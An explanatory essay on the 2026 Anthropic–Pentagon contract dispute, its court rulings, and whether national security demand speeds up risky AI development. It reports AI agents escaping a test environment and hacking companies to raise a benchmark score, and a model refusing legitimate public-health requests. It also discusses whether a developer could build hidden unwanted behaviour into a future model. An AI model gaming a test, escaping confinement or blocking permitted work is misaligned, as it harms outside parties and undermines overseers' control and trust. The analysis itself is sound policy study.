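Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The order quotes one subsection heading, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

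A contract term of this kind doesn't itself reduce testing, but Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". If a developer's restrictions disappear while military testing shrinks, fewer people can catch a bad use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email from December to March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses of Claude.

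Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The government's measures

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

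These measures threatened far more than Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's yearly value. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael set out the official justification in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and complained about the company's conduct in the press. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

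Judge Lin saw the threat to use the Defense Production Act as further evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, because using that law would have meant treating Anthropic as essential. That inference is questionable, since depending on a supplier may itself give a military reason to fear sabotage. The email indicating that the two sides were close to signing a contract is harder to reconcile with such a fear.

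### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed suits in both California and Washington on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures challenged in her court. She left the Pentagon free to replace Claude under ordinary purchasing rules.

On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

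The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
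| Missing procedural steps | Unlawful and harmful | Harmless |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law does require one.

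The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and each had evidence for its view. The Pentagon had sought the contract term for months, and Hegseth's January memorandum applied it to every supplier, which supports the view that Anthropic's refusal caused the break. But Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance", and he extended the ban to business unrelated to the military. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but anger at the company's public statements better explains the wider boycott. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to impose that boycott.

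Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the ruling leaves in place a permanent injunction against the measures Judge Lin struck down, but allows the Pentagon to order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.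 Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it declines to.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of a battle, but the evidence before the district court contradicted this. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot reach it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it.

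The government dropped this claim but kept a weaker one, that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a future model before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

The weaker claim is technically plausible because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, as the experiments with nuclear crises suggest. But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are opaque. The government distinguished Anthropic from other developers on the grounds that it could not trust the company.

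### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who set the limits on military force. Commanders answer to these elected officials, while Anthropic answers to its shareholders. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to follow several sets of private rules, any of which might change under a new chief executive.

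Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

Suppose a warship has two minutes to stop 30 incoming aircraft, and its software can assign and fire interceptors by itself. Most of the aircraft are drones, but one may have a pilot. The captain has no time to work out whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers this case. Michael told the district court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is what they proposed, it was unworkable for urgent decisions.

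However, the proposal would have given Anthropic much less than a veto. The company could not see or stop the Pentagon's use of Claude, so it could only complain or sue after learning of a breach. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard defence contracts also require a supplier to keep working during a dispute. If Anthropic's agreement included that clause, the company could not lawfully have stopped work in protest.

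The Pentagon also said it had no wish to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. By that account, the bans would have had little effect on the Pentagon for now. It could still object to a company setting the terms, but a spokesman's assurance is much easier to withdraw than a contract clause.

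### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. It justified the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An analyst may catch a mistake Claude makes in a summary, but a mistake in a weapon that fires without approval could kill someone before anyone notices.

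This argument is strong because a developer sees failures across millions of uses that a military test may never reproduce. It supports a temporary ban, since a later model might pass the tests. But the Pentagon knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as how Claude performs with classified data and the reliability of the soldiers or older software it would replace. The best judgement would probably draw on tests by both organisations.

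Amodei defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Toh and Ayoub give examples of how government agencies obtain data that could be used this way: the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, and the Coast Guard has bought a tool that gathers and analyses social media posts.

Imagine that an agency buys a year of location data for a million phones. If an analyst needs ten minutes to work out where one owner lives, works and worships, the whole set would take:

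- analyst time = 1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours
- at 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 83 years

Searching purchased data to identify people, such as everyone who had attended a protest, used to take too much labour to be practical. Software could do it in days. If buying the data is lawful, government lawyers might conclude that analysing it is lawful too. Toh and Ayoub argue that the government should need a warrant for much of this information, so the legality is disputed.

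Anthropic's technical knowledge carries less weight here. Its engineers can explain what Claude makes possible, but they have no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Congress should decide that. Until it does, though, a company can reasonably decline to sell a service that it thinks the law fails to control.

### Contracts, refusals and military rules

Three kinds of limit can stop a military from misusing an AI model, and the dispute affected them differently.

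| Limit | How it works | Who controls it | Effect of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid a use on paper | The supplier and the buyer | The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" and excluded a supplier that refused |
| Trained refusals | The model declines a request | The developer | A court accepted them as part of a case for exclusion |
| Military testing and rules of engagement | Tests reject unsuitable models, and orders set out when troops may use force | The Pentagon | No known change to the rules, but a hurried replacement of Claude |

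The argument between Amodei and Michael was mainly about contract terms, but the appeals court's ruling may matter more for trained refusals. Mondaq reports that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations, even though Anthropic can't access installed models. Signing an "any lawful use" clause would not solve that problem, because it would not change how the model responds.

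One modest example before the courts came from 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice. These refusals obstructed legitimate work, but refusals can also stop an intruder with a stolen password from getting help with a biological weapon. A developer that wants to avoid exclusion now has a reason to train its military models to refuse less.

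The dispute may have affected testing mainly through its deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a "fast-tracked migration" and the first wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Vetting Anthropic had taken 18 months, but the Pentagon gave itself about seven to replace Claude. Some alternatives had a head start, such as xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon had already certified for classified systems. But a security certificate doesn't show how a new model will behave in each task Claude used to do. In Payne's simulated crises, different models made very different choices under the same rules.

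Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's bans, it could have used Claude in most of the ways that affect crisis stability. Anthropic's terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, which could include searching for a rival's missile launchers, and Claude was already helping with conventional targeting in Maven. The terms also allowed offensive cyber operations, which might endanger a rival's command system.

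The dispute could still affect how rivals read American intentions. Despite Parnell's denial, a Chinese official might see the punishment of a company that refused to support autonomous weapons as a sign that Washington plans to build them.

### Whether competition weakened safeguards

Competition gave the Pentagon leverage. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

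OpenAI says it kept similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". By this account, OpenAI has one more ban than Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because their wording was narrower, because they matched what it considered existing law, or because OpenAI had not publicly criticised the Pentagon.

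Much depends on how "direct" is interpreted. Toh and Ayoub describe a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for software that turns commanders' orders into missions for drone swarms. One successful entry would use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. If the model gets a place name wrong, the drones may go to the wrong town, yet OpenAI could say that the commander directs the swarm and its model only translates.

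Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, which is the clearest sign that safeguards weakened. Competition was probably one reason, though the Pentagon is so powerful a customer that it might have won the same concessions from a sole supplier. Some of the discarded terms may have blocked harmless work, so how much protection was lost is also unclear.

Suppliers' incentives changed further in September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that agencies might now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. That could push developers to drop their limits or put some of them off military work altogether. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Google, by contrast, kept winning defence contracts after leaving Project Maven,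 Trope notes, including one to detect corrosion on Navy ships.

### Looser permission and more dangerous models

An "any lawful use" clause lets the military do more with an existing model but doesn't make the next model more capable. To show that the dispute sped up the development of dangerous AI, one would need evidence that a company trained a stronger model, or released one with less testing, to win Pentagon work. OpenAI's deal is not such evidence, since a company can sell an existing model on looser terms without building a new one.

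On 7 April, while it was fighting the government in court, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software. The company offered it for defensive cybersecurity, but an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that a defender can repair. According to news reports cited in the district court's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using Mythos.

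By 1 December Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to approved American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. The unwire.hk article *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier trial had confirmed at least 129,000 weaknesses in four months. Anthropic did not publish how serious the weaknesses were or how many had been repaired.

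Less than two weeks earlier, Michael had told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". In May, he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch weaknesses. The government was therefore excluding Anthropic over the permitted uses of one model while seeking access to another with more dangerous abilities.

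## Whether national security demand speeds up risky AI development

National security demand could lead companies to train or release more capable AI models before anyone has tested them properly. Governments might cause this by paying for development, shielding companies from regulation, keeping outside reviewers away from secret work, or spreading the fear that a rival will get ahead. The 2026 American debate over whether to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, provides some evidence about each route.

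### The debate over slowing down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

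A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary, but the signatories weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

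In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

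Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, but President Trump did not. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as replying that "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

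On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he also called for new legislation. Days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Congress that "America must win the global AI competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

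| Month in 2026 | Who | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Paused model training | Its agents had hacked other companies |
| September | Amodei | Slow down, but stay ahead of China | AI was speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack |
| September | Trump | No slowdown | The winner in AI wins overall |
| September | Johnson | No moratorium | China would catch up |
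| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model | Better security and control, not an incident |
| December | Huang | Win the competition | National security, prosperity and democratic values |

Politicians cited rivalry with China as a reason to continue developing AI, while companies slowed down mainly because of concerns about security and control. Rivalry can also be a reason to slow down. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them would wipe out much of the company's lead.

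Commercial interests complicate all these statements. Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would require, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay.

### Military contracts and commercial money

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The Pentagon could spend less, so the ceiling isn't income. OpenAI, Google and xAI also signed agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025. If all four had the same ceiling and the Pentagon spent every dollar, the companies would together receive:

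- over the two years: 4 × $200 million = $800 million
- per year: $800 million / 2 = $400 million

The Los Angeles Times reports that leading AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop the technology and build data centres. Even if the total were $200 billion, the full $800 million would cover only 0.4 per cent of it.

Military income is also small compared with commercial revenue. In a year, Anthropic's agreement could bring in at most 5% of the 2026 revenue the company feared losing in its dispute with the government.

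Investors provide far more money than the Pentagon does. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, and the Pentagon was still calling the company a supply chain risk at the time.

Some military AI contracts are larger, such as Palantir's for Maven, which has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion. But a frontier model is only one component of Maven, so most of that money doesn't pay for training new models. Military money may matter more to companies like Palantir and Anduril than to frontier model developers, though it could become more important to those developers if private investors lost confidence. For now, direct military payments do little to explain the speed of frontier AI development.

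### Protection from regulation

Governments could affect AI development more by declining to regulate it than through national security demand. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists several steps Trump has taken to reduce regulation. He scrapped the previous administration's AI policies when he took office. His July 2025 plan called for removing rules that "hinder America's ability to lead", and a December 2025 order sought to protect developers from differing state laws.

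National security was only one of the reasons for these steps. The stated purpose of the December order was to spare companies inconsistent and costly rules, a reason that does not depend on competition with China. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump sees AI as critical for global competition but also as an engine of the American stock market.

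Security concerns have also led to more oversight. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The main federal response to the autumn debate was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its four layers:

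- internal controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- a team inside the company that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

These measures could catch some of the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what the audit covers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop new models.

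The accord could still lead to regulation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also limit AI systems that build their own successors and slow frontier development. The Democrats will control Congress in 2027, and WPXI reports that some Republicans may support new rules, but any bill would face a president who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

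### Secrecy and outside review

AI developers are best placed to learn from their models' mistakes, but secrecy hides the mistakes made in classified work. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so if the model misreads an intelligence report, the company will learn of the error only if the Pentagon tells it. Other developers whose models have the same weakness may never hear about the error.

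The Hugging Face attack became public within days, partly because the agents had broken into an ordinary company. If agents in a classified test had broken into another classified network, officials might have kept the incident secret for years, and the employees would have had one less reason to write their letter.

The government has responded with internal accountability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum on AI in national security that makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following the rules, in a chain of responsibility that runs up to the elected president. The memorandum gives these officials a duty to act on failures, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether they do.

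Military work probably makes outside review of AI harder, but even without it, companies would keep secrets for commercial reasons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that AI developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### How far behind is China?

Amodei's plan for slowing AI development would let American companies slow by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

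China's best models trail American ones by about six or seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which draws partly on data from the research group Epoch. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers.

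These estimates suggest how much a slowdown might cost. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each adds 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If American developers gave up half their computing power, and distillation still recovered 6.5 months, their lead would be:

- before: 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months
- after: 13 − 3.25 − 6.5 = 3.25 months

American companies would lose half their lead but stay ahead. Holding finished models back for longer might reduce their lead even less, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new answers to copy. That benefit is smaller if American companies are already preventing this copying, known as distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. A delay would also not stop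 a spy from stealing an unreleased model.

Better estimates of the American lead in AI may not reduce the fear of losing it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that whenever a new measurement shows an American lead, people find another reason to worry, such as China's electricity supply or its engineers. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into an equivalent amount of computing. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

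If no lead is ever large enough, rivalry with China becomes a permanent reason to continue.

### A model of a race

A formal model shows how fear of a rival can make every competitor less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so:

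- score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the rivalry between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

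Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 for Team A and 0.5 for Team B. Suppose also that e is 1, so a team gains nothing if its rival wins. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.3, which is its capability minus its safety level. B can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. This would give B almost a 20 per cent chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to letting A win. To prevent this, A has to cut its own safety level to about 0.2, where B could not overtake it even without any precautions. The chance of disaster is then about 80 per cent.

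Now suppose e is 0.5 and A again chooses 0.4. If B lets A win, B can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If B overtakes A, it can expect slightly less than 0.2, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1:

- e = 1: 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, an 80 per cent chance of disaster
- e = 0.5: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, a 60 per cent chance of disaster
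- e = 0.2: 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, no chance of disaster

The teams' abilities are the same in all three cases. If a government persuades its companies that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic, it raises e, and therefore the risk, even if it awards no contracts.

Armstrong and his colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

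| Teams | Rivalry (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make an AI race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut its precautions to catch up. However, a team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, so it is sometimes safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

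The risk falls if skill matters much more than skipping precautions. If μ, the relative importance of skill, is 2 instead of 1, two bitter rivals both choose complete safety when neither knows its own capability or the other's.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The model has only one winner, but Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If second place is nearly as good as first, a company has less reason to take risks to win. But then more than one company's precautions matter. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

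Harm can also occur before anyone wins the race. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a product launch. OpenAI also lost training time because of the incident, which shows that cutting precautions doesn't always make a team faster.

The teams in the model can't make agreements because none can check what the others are doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make such checks possible. They would reveal how careful each company is, whereas the information that raises the risk in the model is about how capable each team is.

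The model supports part of Amodei's case for limiting chip sales to China, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the limits may make the rivalry worse. If they increase A's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise e from 0.5 to 1, the safety level A can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times saw both American positions, slowing down and pressing on, as attempts to contain China. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese developers think, but if the Chinese government shares the experts' view, a slowdown combined with tighter chip limits won't persuade it to slow down too.

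### Arguments for and against racing

Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could dominate other countries and suppress freedom permanently. If that is likely, accepting some danger to build it first may be the lesser evil. Amodei believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

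*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines this reasoning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or will race.

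On these assumptions, two states face a prisoner's dilemma. The paper gives each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this leaves out the danger of racing itself. They list five catastrophes that racing could make more likely. Developers might lose control of an AI with harmful goals, or someone might use an obedient AI to seize power. Rapid changes might cause society to break down, or people might gradually hand control to machines. Finally, a state that expects its rival's AGI to dominate it might start a war to prevent that, which is the closest of the five to older worries about strategic stability.

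Suppose any race, even by one state, adds a danger that costs both states an amount k. Let q be the chance that the rival races. A state then does better by racing if:

- (4 − k)(1 − q) + (2 − k)q > 3(1 − q) − kq, or q > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

If k is 1.5, racing makes sense once the chance that the rival will race, q, is above 20 per cent. If k is 3, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. These percentages are illustrations because, as the paper warns, only the ranking of the original payoffs has meaning. The reasoning is the same as in Ellsberg's calculation, in which a government strikes first once it thinks an attack is likely enough. The argument against racing is therefore much stronger if governments can lower q, and the paper recommends doing so through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could help,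 but only if it gives each side some evidence of what the other is doing.

Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI would slow safety research. Amodei accepts that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thinks researchers now have an almost endless amount to learn from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the need for more powerful models to study is now a weak reason to race.

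Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in frontier models would become military dominance when factories, energy, alliances and supplies also decide wars. The PLA's use of freely available models supports his doubt, since its institutes could build military tools without leading at the frontier. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

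### Whether security claims lower safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that talk of an arms race is already weakening safety standards. Engineers have long built nuclear and other defence systems to agreed limits on acceptable risk, but no such limits exist for AI. They argue that companies and some AI safety groups have used the supposed race to justify military use of models that would fail traditional safety tests. In their view, claims that AI is essential to national security make the armed forces less secure.

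Military demand can raise standards, but only if the buyer keeps enough testers and lets them delay a system that fails. Soldiers need software to work under fire, so armed forces should arguably be stricter than ordinary customers, and the Pentagon's long vetting of Anthropic fits this argument. But a system can protect secrets and still give bad advice, and the Pentagon has also cut back its central testing, demanded looser contract terms and hurried to replace Claude.

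### Cause or coincidence

Frontier AI would probably advance quickly without military interest, since companies can earn far more from commercial customers than from militaries. To show that national security demand makes development riskier, researchers would need evidence that a company or government acted differently because of that demand.

Internal company documents would be the most direct evidence that national security demand speeds up risky AI development. They might show that managers shortened a test or moved up a training run to meet a Pentagon deadline or respond to a new Chinese model. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company that wants less regulation for commercial reasons can also cite competition with China.

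Researchers could also compare companies. Suppose developers with military contracts cut their testing from ten weeks to six, while developers without them cut theirs from ten to seven. The extra effect associated with the contracts would be:

- (10 − 6) − (10 − 7) = 1 week

The other three weeks would need a different explanation. Even the one week might not be due to the contracts, because companies that were already in a hurry may be more likely to seek military work.

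Losing its military contracts in early 2026, when it broke with the Pentagon, doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's AI development. The company announced Mythos in April, raised a record sum in November and delayed its next model only when it decided that its own security and alignment standards were too low. This is rough evidence, from only one company, against the importance of contract money. Fear of China could still be speeding up development, since Amodei continued to cite it after the contracts ended.

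Auditors with security clearances could test the effect of secrecy by comparing how often developers learn of serious errors in classified and ordinary use. Researchers could test the effect on regulation by checking whether politicians become more willing to support rules when the American lead over China grows. Qian's account suggests that they don't, in which case politicians may be citing China to justify decisions they would make anyway.

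Anthropic's delay in training may soon provide better evidence of how fear of falling behind affects AI development. UA.News reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if its security has not improved enough. If Anthropic instead resumed training before meeting its own standard, and its records showed that it did so because of a rival's new model, that would be much stronger evidence that competition makes development riskier. It would be evidence of a national security effect only if the rival were Chinese, because a new model from OpenAI could put the same pressure on the company.
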